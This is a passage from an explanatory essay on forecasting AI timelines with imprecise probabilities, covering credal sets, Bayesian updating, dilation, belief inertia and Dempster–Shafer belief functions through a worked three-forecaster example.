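If there is evidence about which forecasters are more reliable, it makes sense to use it to set the weights. Without such evidence, choosing the weights is just as hard as choosing the probability was. Equal weights aren't as neutral as they look, because the resulting average depends on who happens to be on the panel. If a fourth forecaster joined who agreed with forecaster three about everything, the average for EARLY would drop to 0.20, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI. People can choose the weights by intuition,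 but intuition may be biased in unfamiliar subjects, and it is hard to know in which direction.

The third objection gives imprecise forecasters the most trouble. If 0.25 is arbitrary, the endpoints 0.05 and 0.50 seem just as arbitrary, and choosing two such numbers hardly seems better than choosing one. The usual answer is that the endpoints stand for a vague boundary, like the number of grains of sand it takes to make a heap. Any exact boundary is somewhat arbitrary, but a range at least doesn't rank all the values inside it. Sceptics can ask how much support a distribution needs to belong in the set, and nobody has a formula for that. The intuition that 0.90 is too high for EARLY may be stronger than the intuition that 0.25 is better than 0.40, but otherwise much the same.

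How much this matters depends on the decision. If the ticket that pays $100 when the outcome is EARLY costs $25, someone with a range of 0.05 to 0.50 is undecided, and so is someone with a range of 0.10 to 0.40. At $45, the first person is still undecided, but the second thinks the ticket is too expensive. When an endpoint settles a decision, it needs as much justification as a single probability would.

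Some people who dislike acting on poorly supported probabilities treat that dislike as a matter of values. They keep a single credence but are reluctant to risk much on it when little evidence supports it. They don't have to decide which credences belong in a set, although they still have to say how little evidence is too little.

### Should governments use these numbers at all?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes the public an explanation when it restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping developers from releasing AI models openly. In their view, an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction is not an explanation by itself. They don't object to academics producing such estimates or to companies using them. They think a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three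 ways, none of which works for extinction.

The inductive way to estimate a probability is to look at how often similar things have happened. Insurers do this with car accidents, and choosing a different set of past drivers might change their estimate by 20%, which they can tolerate. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. We can't learn much from any of these about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

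Defenders of forecasting reply that people often have to judge events without a clear precedent, and can do it usefully. On Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, when some commentators still insisted it wouldn't happen. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a fair answer to the claim that unusual events can't be forecast, but it is less convincing for extinction, because Russia had already invaded Ukraine in 2014 and new evidence about its troops arrived every week.

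The deductive way is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. This works quite well for asteroids, because astronomers can use thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, and can use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters have tried something similar for AGI by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain and estimating how much that is. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions much shakier than the ones about asteroids. Their criticism applies directly to timelines, since forecasters mainly use such calculations to estimate when AGI will arrive.

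Even a lot of data may not help if the forecast goes far beyond it. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, uses a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which attacks become rarer in a regular way as the death toll rises. Extending this trend to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next 50 years. But if the trend bends down very slightly among the largest attacks, the estimate could be a thousand or more times lower.

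That leaves subjective probabilities, which rest on a forecaster's judgment. After participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave practically zero.

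How the question is asked can matter even more than who answers it. titotal recounts that the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. When it gave people examples of unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, so at least one of the two medians must be very wrong.

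One explanation, which titotal calls humility bias, is that people who know little about an event think it would be overconfident to give it less than a few per cent. Someone who reasoned this way might give the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years, which is about 700 times too high. Anyone using Ord's argument needs to guard against the same mistake. Humility about the date is a good reason for a broad distribution, but it doesn't by itself justify giving any particular few years a 10% chance.

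A good track record may not make up for the lack of an explanation, because a forecaster can have one while overestimating small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never forecasts below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a floor of ε worsens that forecaster's Brier score by an average of ε³/3 per question, or about 0.0000003 for a 1% floor. This is so small compared with the effect of luck that they calculate it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing who was better.

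The figure of a trillion questions, however, assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and about 80,000 questions would be enough. That is still far more than any forecaster is likely to answer. And if the questions were all about elections and benchmarks, the answers would provide little evidence about extinction.

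Precise probabilities are easier to defend for timelines. The three forecasters' probabilities for EARLY differ by a factor of ten rather than a million, and nobody has to measure skill at judging one-in-a-million events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, as long as it is clear what would count as reaching them. That can be hard to specify. They cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96%. They agree with the 96%, but only because the question is about passing graduate exams, which they think is weak evidence of whether AI will replace workers.

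Transformative AI is a vaguer milestone than an exam, but Ord defends using it in his Forethought essay. He compares it to a cloud on a mountain, which hikers can sensibly plan to walk through even though they won't be able to say exactly when they entered it. That is a reasonable argument for using the milestone in planning, but it doesn't help anyone score the forecast.

A government that refuses to use probabilities still has to make some guess about the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of possible risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is a forecast without a number. Their range of possible estimates is very close to an imprecise probability, and a minister could reasonably ask what the range is.

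Numbers also make some mistakes easier to catch. Suppose an official puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if AI helped someone shut down the national power grid, which the official gives a 1% chance. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. If the official had only said "negligible", "worrying" and "unlikely", the inconsistency would have been harder to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against justifying costly restrictions with a single extinction probability, but a much weaker one against giving officials a carefully explained range for a timeline.

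### Testing a particular forecast

A forecaster who can't decide whether to give one distribution or several can start with two medians, say 2040 and 2050, and look for a reason to prefer one other than that it feels about right. If there is no such reason, or there are reasons on both sides and no way to tell which are stronger, the forecaster should keep both medians and all those in between. Then they can try dates further apart. Someone who knows the field well may have good grounds for thinking 2060 too late or 2030 too early, and the dates at which such grounds appear roughly show how wide the range should be.

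Another test is to imagine a small piece of new evidence. In 2023, nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Suppose someone has studied whether a pause would make a catastrophe less likely, and puts the probability at 0.5. Learning that the letter actually had 40,000 signatures would be slight evidence that a pause would help. Someone whose credence was exactly 0.5 should now lean that way. If they still feel just as undecided, they were only using 0.5 to mean that they didn't know.

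Another check is to repeat the forecast from a different starting point, for example by estimating the speed of research instead of the date of arrival. If the two answers are close, a single distribution is probably good enough. If they are as far apart as 1/3 and 2/3, the forecaster should report both, unless they can explain why one method is better.

Finally, it helps to check whether the choice of distribution changes the decision. The book in the earlier example is worth V, or nothing if the outcome is EARLY. If the probability of EARLY is between 0.05 and 0.50, the book's expected value is between 0.95V and 0.5V. If the author's other project is certain to be worth 0.4V, the book is the better choice whichever forecaster is right, and any one of their distributions will do. If the other project is worth 0.7V, the decision depends on how the forecasters are weighted. With equal weights,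 the book is worth 0.75V and the author should write it. With half the weight on forecaster one, it is worth about 0.69V and the author should choose the other project.

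## Building and updating a set of probability distributions

A forecaster who uses several probability distributions must choose which ones to include, work out what they imply together, and revise them as evidence arrives. The calculations need little more than Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. Choosing the distributions takes more judgment, and revising them sometimes gives results that many people find absurd.

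### Lower and upper bounds

A credal set C is a set of probability distributions over the same outcomes, here EARLY, MIDDLE and LATE. The lower probability of an event A is the smallest probability that any member of C gives it, and the upper probability is the largest:

lower P(A) = min p(A) and upper P(A) = max p(A), for p in C.

With the three forecasters as members, EARLY has the interval [0.05, 0.50], MIDDLE [0.25, 0.35] and LATE [0.20, 0.70].

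These bounds don't add up as ordinary probabilities do. The upper probabilities of EARLY and MIDDLE sum to 0.85, but no forecaster gives arrival by the end of 2040 more than 0.80, because the forecaster with the highest probability for EARLY doesn't have the highest for MIDDLE. The safe method is to calculate the probability of arrival by the end of 2040 from each distribution in the set. The results are 0.80, 0.55 and 0.30, so the interval is [0.30, 0.80]. An event's upper probability also always equals 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. The opposite here is LATE, which has a lower probability of 0.20, so the upper probability is again 0.80.

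Expected values have bounds too:

lower E(f) = min Σ p(ω) f(ω) and upper E(f) = max Σ p(ω) f(ω), for p in C.

A contract might pay $100 if the outcome is EARLY, cost $100 if it is LATE and do nothing if it is MIDDLE. The forecasters would value it at $30, −$25 and −$65, so its expected value ranges from −$65 to $30. In *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, the statistician Walley (1996) interprets such bounds as buying and selling prices, like the $5 and $50 for the ticket on EARLY. In standard probability theory the two prices are the same, an assumption Walley calls the "Bayesian dogma of precision".

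Many theorists also require a credal set to be convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of its members. Averaging the distributions of forecasters one and three gives 0.275 for EARLY, 0.275 for MIDDLE and 0.45 for LATE, so a convex set that contains both distributions also contains this average. The smallest convex set containing a given set of distributions is their convex hull. On a graph of the probabilities of EARLY and MIDDLE, the three forecasters' distributions are the corners of a triangle, and their hull is the whole triangle.

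The triangle holds infinitely many distributions, but the corners are enough to find the bounds. If r is a mixture of p and q with weights λ and 1 − λ, then

E_r(f) = λE_p(f) + (1 − λ)E_q(f).

A weighted average never lies outside the range of the numbers it averages. Mixing forecasters' distributions therefore can't produce an expected value outside the range of the forecasters' own, and the lowest and highest expected values always occur at corners of the set.

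Levi, in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, makes convexity a basic requirement, meaning that the set must include every weighted average of the distributions in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason against this requirement. Suppose two experts agree that X and Y are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other 2/3. Their average gives "both X and Y" a probability of 5/18, whereas independence would require 1/4. Under the average, X is evidence for Y, which neither expert believes. This is a reason for caution about adding averages to the set when a timeline estimate multiplies the probabilities of separate steps, such as getting enough chips and good enough algorithms. Adding them doesn't change the bounds on the probability of a single event.

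### Choosing the members

The first step in building the set is to define the event being forecast. Every distribution in the set must use the same event, threshold and deadline, or the resulting interval will reflect disagreement about definitions as well as about AI. The next step is to list candidate distributions. These could be published forecasts, the outputs of one model under different assumptions, or two forecasts by the same person, one starting from dates and the other from the speed of research.

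Then the forecaster needs an admission rule, preferably written down before anyone has calculated the bounds, since it is tempting to admit whichever members give a convenient answer. A rule can go by credentials, by argument (a candidate stays unless someone can point to the mistake in it) or by past predictions. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025), a machine-learning paper, a model stays in the set if

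(probability it gave to the data) ÷ (probability the best model gave to the data) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold between 0 and 1. Raising α narrows the intervals, with the danger that the truth falls outside. In one of the paper's examples, a threshold of 0.9 does leave it out. For transformative AI there is a further difficulty, because the available data are mostly benchmark results, and a model may predict those well and still be wrong about when the world will change.

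After taking the hull, the forecaster should check what it implies about questions that weren't asked directly, such as how likely transformative AI is to arrive by 2030 if it arrives by 2040. Forecaster one's distribution gives 0.50/0.80, or about 0.63, and forecaster three's gives 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. If either figure looks absurd, the distribution behind it has a problem that trimming the interval won't fix.

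This check requires the distributions themselves. The three intervals for EARLY, MIDDLE and LATE alone would give a range of 0.13 to 0.67, because they also allow combinations outside the triangle, such as 0.50 for EARLY with 0.25 for MIDDLE.

### A forecast of 0.4%

A very low estimate from 2023 shows how hard it can be to decide whether a distribution belongs in the set. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the probability of AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. It was entered in an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put that probability between roughly 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of ten events that would all have to happen, each conditional on the earlier ones. These include 60% for inventing the algorithms, 16% for running the system for less than $25 an hour, 60% for making cheap, capable robots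 in large numbers and 70% for avoiding derailment by war.

Part of the gap comes from how the event was interpreted. The contest defined AGI as something like AI that can quickly and affordably be trained to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already in large-scale use by 2043. A judge who only required the systems to exist was forecasting a condition that is easier to meet. The estimate would also need adjusting before it could be used in the running example, which has a different threshold and different dates.

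If everyone did mean the same thing, a rule based on credentials would probably admit the estimate, since Sanders worked at OpenAI and had finished 15th of about 10,000 entrants in a technology forecasting tournament. Under a rule based on argument, admission would depend on whether the multiplication is sound. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. They name two ways it could mislead, by overlooking alternative routes to AGI or by failing to raise the later probabilities to reflect success in the earlier steps, and believe they have avoided both. The answer is still sensitive to the ten probabilities. Their geometric mean is about 58%, and if it were 80% the result would be 11%, inside the judges' range.

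Including the essay's estimate widens the judges' interval from [0.10, 0.45] to [0.004, 0.45]. A ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2043 would then be a clear bargain only if it cost less than 40 cents, rather than less than $10. It seems wrong to exclude a carefully argued forecast just because it is extreme, but readers need to know that a single essay accounts for the whole change, so it makes sense to publish both intervals.

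### Several experts or one person

The convex hull of several experts' probability distributions is easy to build and, unlike an average, doesn't change when a new forecaster agrees entirely with an existing one. But adding experts can never narrow the hull, however much they agree. Its width also depends on which experts are included. Three people from the same laboratory might produce a narrow hull simply because they read the same papers.

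The alternative is to ask one well-informed person for bounds. These need checking, because people's bounds often don't fit together. For example, no probability distribution gives EARLY at least 0.30, MIDDLE at least 0.40 and LATE at least 0.40, because these add up to 1.10. Someone with those bounds should be willing to pay $110 for three $100 tickets, one on each outcome, even though only one can pay out. Bounds can also be too loose, which is a milder fault. If EARLY is in [0.05, 0.50] and MIDDLE is in [0.25, 0.35], LATE must be between 0.15 and 0.70, so a stated range of 0.10 to 0.80 needs tightening.

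People may find comparisons easier than numbers. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, imagines someone making three judgments about a football team: a win is no more likely than not, a win is at least as likely as a draw, and a draw is at least as likely as a loss. The distributions that satisfy all three form a triangle, in which the probability of a win runs from 1/3 to 1/2, a draw from 1/4 to 1/2 and a loss from 0 to 1/3. A forecaster could build a timeline in the same way from judgments such as "LATE is at least as likely as EARLY". Here too it is best to keep the whole set rather than only the intervals. A bet that gains $1 on a win and loses $1 on a draw never has a negative expected value under the three judgments, but the intervals alone would allow an expected value as low as −$1/6.

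The wording of a question may affect which end of their range a person reports. *Imprecise Probability I*, a comment on an online forum, suggests this as a reason why surveys get earlier dates when they fix the probability and ask for the year than when they fix the year and ask for the probability. Someone with a set of distributions might use the one that reaches 50% soonest when asked for the year of a 50% chance, but the one that gives the lowest probability when asked for the chance by a given year. A person whose set contained the three forecasters' distributions could then say both that the chance reaches 50% by 2030 and that the chance by 2030 is 5%. Nobody has shown that respondents do this, but the possibility is a good reason to ask directly for a lowest and a highest probability.

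The two kinds of set can also call for different treatment, because having no definite credence is different from having one but being unable to identify it (Levi, 1985, *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*). An expert whose bounds are only guesses at their own credence should settle on a best estimate and use it consistently. This doesn't work for a funder who can't choose between three experts, because the funder has no definite credence to estimate.

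### Updating on new evidence

The standard way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each member separately. After an observation B, a member's probability for EARLY becomes

p(EARLY | B) = p(B | EARLY) p(EARLY) ÷ p(B).

Suppose that in 2027 an AI system completes a demanding research project, and everyone agrees this had a probability of 0.8 if the outcome is EARLY, 0.4 if MIDDLE and 0.2 if LATE. Forecaster one had given this result a total probability of 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.56, so their probability of EARLY rises from 0.50 to 0.40/0.56, or about 0.71.

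| | EARLY before | Probability given to the observation | EARLY after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster one | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Forecaster two | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Forecaster three | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The interval for EARLY goes from [0.05, 0.50] to about [0.14, 0.71], and the interval for LATE goes from [0.20, 0.70] to about [0.07, 0.50]. The LATE interval narrows slightly. Both ends of the EARLY interval rise, as they should, but the interval also widens because the same evidence moves a probability of 0.50 much further than one of 0.05. An interval can therefore widen after good evidence without anyone having made a mistake.

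With more evidence of the same kind, the forecasters' probabilities eventually converge. After a second, independent observation of equal strength, the range for EARLY is about [0.32, 0.85], and after five observations it is [0.85, 0.98]. This convergence depends on the forecasters agreeing about how likely the observations are under each outcome. If forecaster three thought the research project equally likely under all three outcomes, their probability would stay at 0.05, and the range for EARLY after the first observation would be [0.05, 0.71].

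### Dilation

Sometimes an interval widens whatever the forecaster learns. For example, someone might toss a fair coin out of sight. An informant who knows how it landed and whether EARLY is true then reveals only whether "the coin landed heads" and "the outcome is EARLY" agree (are both true or both false).

Before the informant speaks, every member of the set gives heads a probability of 0.5. Let e be a member's probability for EARLY. If the statements agree, that member's probability for heads becomes

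0.5e ÷ [0.5e + 0.5(1 − e)] = e.

If the statements agree, the probability of heads therefore goes from exactly 0.5 to the interval [0.05, 0.50]. If they disagree, it becomes 1 − e, which gives [0.50, 0.95]. This is dilation, which *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) defines as the case where the new interval contains the old one whatever is observed.

The philosopher Roger White thinks dilation shows that something is wrong with imprecise credences. In his version, the person knows nothing about the other statement, so their credence in heads widens to [0, 1] whichever answer they get. Yet the answer hardly seems relevant to the coin. White argues that if the person can see in advance that their credence will become [0, 1], it should be [0, 1] already.

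Each forecaster, though, behaves sensibly. Forecaster three is almost sure that EARLY is false, so on hearing that the statements agree, they conclude that the coin probably landed tails. Forecaster one gives EARLY an even chance, so they learn nothing about the coin. Each forecaster's present 0.5 is also the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. They now disagree about the coin because they already disagreed about AI. In White's version, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the two answers lead to the same interval for heads but to different sets of distributions, so the person ends up in a different state depending on the answer. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* found that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, which suggests that the problem is not specific to credal sets.

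Dilation can still make decisions harder in practice. Before the informant speaks, a ticket that pays $100 on heads is clearly worth buying for $40. If the statements agree, the ticket is worth between $5 and $50, and the buyer no longer knows whether to buy it. With precise probabilities, free information never makes a decision worse on average, but dilation undermines that result for imprecise ones. Dilation could also occur in real forecasting. An AI company that stops publishing might have made a breakthrough or run out of results, and a forecaster with no idea which is more likely may have a wider probability interval after hearing the news.

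Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the “Problem” of Dilation*, consider two kinds of remedy: changing the rule for updating and forbidding the sets that dilate. Forbidding these sets looks very restrictive, because the example needs only a fair coin and an unrelated event with an imprecise probability, and we would have to give up one or the other. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) instead adds further levels of confidence on top of the set. Dilation can still occur at the lower levels, and the argument that the highest level avoids it rests partly on a conjecture.

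### Inertia

A forecaster who wants to assume nothing might start with every probability for EARLY from 0 to 1. Unfortunately, no amount of ordinary evidence will then narrow the interval. Let x be a member's starting probability, and let a and b be the probabilities of the evidence if EARLY is true and if it is false. The new probability is

ax ÷ [ax + b(1 − x)].

The formula gives 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1. Because it is continuous, the members in between still cover every value between 0 and 1. The update changes each of those members but leaves the interval the same, which philosophers call belief inertia.

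An example that Levi discusses shows how strange it can seem when evidence leaves a range of probabilities unchanged. One urn holds 90 black balls and 10 white ones, and another holds 10 black and 90 white. Someone draws a black ball from one of the urns, and you have no idea which. Most people would say that it probably came from the mostly black urn. But if your probability for that urn started at [0, 1], it stays at [0, 1]. The philosopher Henry Kyburg had a rule that gives 0.9 instead. Levi insists that "there is no free lunch" and rejects the rule because it extracts a definite probability from total ignorance.

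Leaving out 0 and 1 doesn't help. Bradley's *Coherence, Learning and Invariance* takes the set of all beta distributions, a standard family for representing opinions about a coin's bias, and shows that its interval for heads remains everything between 0 and 1 after any number of tosses. This is because, for any run of tosses, the set includes some distributions that the results barely change. For example, one distribution in the set is equivalent to having already seen a million tails. After 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, it still gives the next head a probability of about 0.0009.

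Sets that seem to update well can also show inertia. In *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, Cattaneo describes a standard model of repeated trials in which, after seven successes in nine, the lower probability of success on the next trial is 0.7. If each report has any chance of being wrong, even one in a billion, the lower probability drops to 0. This happens because the set includes distributions that gave failure a probability near 1, and these can now account for the seven successes as reporting errors. Evidence about AI progress is never free of errors, so this is a serious problem for anyone who starts from near ignorance.

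This doesn't trouble Walley, who regards complete ignorance as a trivial state from which nobody should expect to learn. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that complete ignorance is never reasonable. On either view, the solution is to start with a narrower set, but the starting bounds then matter a lot. Suppose each new observation is four times as likely if EARLY is true as if it is false. A lower probability of 0.001 rises above one half after five such observations, and one of 0.000001 does so after ten, but one of 0 stays at 0 however many observations are made.

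Belief inertia is a worse problem for people who think evidence alone should decide which distributions belong in the set. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that inertia is a general difficulty for this view, because the evidence is compatible with so many distributions, including ones that new evidence would barely change. Excluding those requires some principle other than the evidence.

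### Discarding or weighting members by how well they predicted

One such principle is to drop the members that predicted badly. Cattaneo's alpha-cut rule works like the admission threshold above. After each observation, it discards every member that gave the observation less than α times the highest probability any member gave it, then applies Bayes' rule to the rest. For the unreliable reports, a threshold of just 0.01 keeps the lower probability at about 0.70, whether the reports are always right or are wrong 1% of the time.

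In the running example, forecaster three gave the research project exactly half the probability that forecaster one did. With a threshold of 0.5, every forecaster stays in the set and EARLY remains at [0.14, 0.71]. With a threshold of 0.6, forecaster three is removed, though some mixtures that include their view stay in the hull, and EARLY is at about [0.30, 0.71]. This small change in α doubles the lower probability, and the evidence doesn't determine which threshold is right. The most drastic rule in *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009) keeps only the members that gave the observation the highest probability. That would leave only forecaster one, with EARLY at exactly 0.71, so a single research project would have ended the disagreement.

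Alpha-cut can also learn too quickly. If EARLY starts at [0, 1] and the threshold is 0.5, an observation that has a probability of 0.8 if EARLY is true and 0.2 if it is false moves the interval to [0.67, 1], which looks very much like Levi's free lunch. A second observation, with a probability of 0.2 if EARLY is true and 0.8 if it is false, should cancel out the first. Instead, the interval ends at [0.33, 1] in this order and at [0, 0.67] in the reverse order. Cattaneo acknowledges that the order of the data can affect the result, and suggests keeping a running record of how well each member has predicted all the data so far. All the members would then have equal records after these two observations, and the interval would return to [0, 1]. Alpha-cut also doesn't prevent dilation in the coin example, because every member gave the informant's answer a probability of 0.5 and so none would be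 discarded.

A gentler method is to give each member a weight and multiply it by the probability that the member gave to the observation. If the three forecasters start with equal weights, their weights become about 0.46, 0.32 and 0.23. But anyone who then averages the forecasts with these weights gets 0.49 for EARLY, the same result as averaging the three forecasts at the start and updating the average. They have a single precise distribution again, and they still have to justify the original weights.

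In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) compared alpha-cut with ordinary updating of a credal set and with calibration, which ties beliefs to observed frequencies. They judged each approach by how well it represents a lack of evidence, whether it avoids bets that are sure to lose, and how much it wins in simulated bets on coins of unknown bias. They found problems with alpha-cut by all three criteria and think that anyone willing to accept alpha-cut's drawbacks would do better with calibration. The most successful player in this line of research so far has used a single distribution that starts by treating every bias as equally likely.

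That game involves thousands of tosses of the same coin, whereas forecasters of transformative AI have no frequencies to observe, so calibration is of little use to them. For most timeline forecasts, the simplest approach is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set and keep the starting bounds away from 0 and 1. Even the 0.4% estimate would rise to about 80% after five independent observations that were each four times as likely if AGI was coming by 2043 as if it was not.

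## Combining separate bodies of evidence with belief functions

Evidence about AI timelines often supports a group of outcomes without distinguishing among them. A trend in AI capabilities might suggest that transformative AI will arrive by 2040 without favouring the years before or after 2030. The slow spread of electricity and computers might suggest that it won't arrive by 2030, without indicating when it will. To update a credal set on such evidence, a forecaster has to say how probable the evidence was under EARLY, MIDDLE and LATE. Belief functions require less of the forecaster, who judges what each body of evidence supports by itself, leaves the rest of their belief uncommitted, and then combines the judgments by a fixed rule.

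The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics of belief functions in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, recalls using the theory to decide which of two rooms in a Kansas house was the original building. His evidence was a few hints from the ceiling and the crawl space, conversations with neighbours, and experience of how people did things in Kansas. Evidence about AI timelines is similarly varied, and no statistical model covers all of it.

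### Mass, belief and plausibility

Let Ω be the set of possible outcomes, here EARLY, MIDDLE and LATE. A body of evidence assigns each set A of outcomes a mass m(A) between 0 and 1, and the masses add up to 1. Mass on "EARLY or MIDDLE" isn't divided between the two. Mass on Ω is the share of belief that the evidence leaves uncommitted, since one of the outcomes is certain to happen. Someone who knows nothing puts all the mass on Ω.

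Two bodies of evidence will serve as an example, with invented masses:

| Set of outcomes | Capability trends | Slow adoption of past technologies |
|---|---|---|
| EARLY | 0.3 | – |
| EARLY or MIDDLE | 0.4 | – |
| MIDDLE or LATE | – | 0.5 |
| All outcomes (Ω) | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The belief in A is the total mass on sets that lie wholly inside A. The plausibility of A is the total mass on sets that overlap with A:

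Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over all non-empty B inside A,

Pl(A) = Σ m(B) over all B that share an outcome with A.

When no mass is assigned to the empty set, a claim's plausibility is also 1 minus the belief in its negation. On capability trends alone, EARLY has a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 1, because nothing in the trends counts against it. Arrival by 2040 has a belief of 0.7, so LATE has a plausibility of 0.3, and its belief is 0.

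A belief of 0 is therefore not the same as disbelief. On the adoption evidence alone, all three outcomes have a belief of 0, but the evidence counts against only EARLY. Ordinary probability can't express this difference, because the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1.

A forecaster needs to know what the masses measure before choosing them. Shafer's standard comparison is with a possibly unreliable witness. Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, imagines a murder witness who has a 0.7 probability of being reliable and testifies that the killer is a man. A standard calculation, which treats the sexes as equally likely if the witness is unreliable, gives a probability of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 that the killer is a man. Smets gives "a man" a belief of 0.7 and "a woman" a belief of 0. The extra 0.15 would be relevant only if someone had picked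 the killer at random from a half-male population.

The 0.3 on EARLY is likewise the chance that capability trends are good enough evidence to establish arrival by 2030. The chance of arrival itself could be much higher, for reasons unrelated to the trends. Judea Pearl interprets belief functions this way, as "probabilities of provability", and Pearl (1990) criticizes the theory on that basis. Experts should give different answers to "How likely is EARLY?" and "How likely is it that this evidence establishes EARLY?", and anyone collecting masses has to make sure they are asking the second question.

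The witness comparison also assumes that what the witness says isn't evidence about whether the witness is reliable. Laskey (2013), in *Belief in Belief Functions*, points out that a belief function doesn't condition on the parts of the evidence for which nobody has specified probabilities. A Bayesian would want to know what an unreliable witness tends to say. If unreliable witnesses always blame a man, then hearing "a man" should lower the chance that this witness is reliable from 0.7 to 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. Smets's calculation keeps it at 0.7. The same problem could arise with capability trends if badly constructed ones nearly always point to an early date. A forecaster can allow for this by lowering the masses, but the theory doesn't require it.

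Supporters of belief functions think these functions represent ignorance better than probabilities do. Smets describes three slips of paper labelled A, B and C. Each has an unknown proposition written on it, and exactly one of the propositions is true. By symmetry, all three deserve equal belief. Smets also sees no reason to believe "A or B" more than C, and the only belief function that satisfies both conditions assigns 0 to A, B, C and "A or B". A Bayesian will reject the second condition, because two slips out of three seem a better bet than one. The example illustrates how the two theories' ideas of ignorance differ, but does little to settle which theory is right.

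### Dempster's rule

To combine two bodies of evidence, take every pair of sets, one from each, multiply their masses and give the product to the outcomes that the two sets share:

| | MIDDLE or LATE (0.5) | All outcomes (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **EARLY (0.3)** | nothing in common: 0.15 | EARLY: 0.15 |
| **EARLY or MIDDLE (0.4)** | MIDDLE: 0.20 | EARLY or MIDDLE: 0.20 |
| **All outcomes (0.3)** | MIDDLE or LATE: 0.15 | All outcomes: 0.15 |

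The top left cell is the conflict, usually written K. It is the probability that both bodies of evidence are sound and contradict each other, which can't happen. Dempster's rule discards it and divides everything else by 1 − K, here 0.85, so that the masses again add up to 1. In symbols, for any non-empty set A,

m(A) = [Σ m₁(B) m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A] ÷ (1 − K).

EARLY ends up with a mass of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. MIDDLE has 0.24, "EARLY or MIDDLE" 0.24, "MIDDLE or LATE" 0.18 and all outcomes 0.18. Adding these up gives the combined beliefs and plausibilities:

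| | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| EARLY | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| MIDDLE | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| LATE | 0 | 0.35 |
| Arrival by 2040 | 0.65 | 1 |

MIDDLE now has the most support of the three, although neither body of evidence singled it out. One pointed to arrival by 2040 and the other to arrival after 2030, and only MIDDLE fits both. Averaging the two can't single out MIDDLE in this way. The order in which the evidence is combined also doesn't matter, which is an advantage over the alpha-cut rule for credal sets.

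Each belief function also defines a credal set, containing every distribution that keeps each event's probability between its belief and its plausibility. However, the two theories handle new evidence differently. Suppose the forecaster learns for certain that LATE is false. Dempster's rule moves the mass on "MIDDLE or LATE" to MIDDLE, and EARLY stays between 0.18 and 0.59. Applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the credal set puts EARLY between 0.18 and 0.71. The upper bound is higher because the set includes a distribution that had put all the "MIDDLE or LATE" mass on LATE, and Bayes' rule removes that mass instead of moving it to MIDDLE.

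Shafer accepts that lower and upper probabilities make a workable theory but insists that it is different from the theory of belief functions. Smets blames most of the errors in this literature on applying Dempster's rule without checking that it suits the user's interpretation. A forecaster who interprets the masses as bounds on an unknown probability has no obvious justification for using the narrower interval that Dempster's rule gives.

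### Counting the same evidence twice

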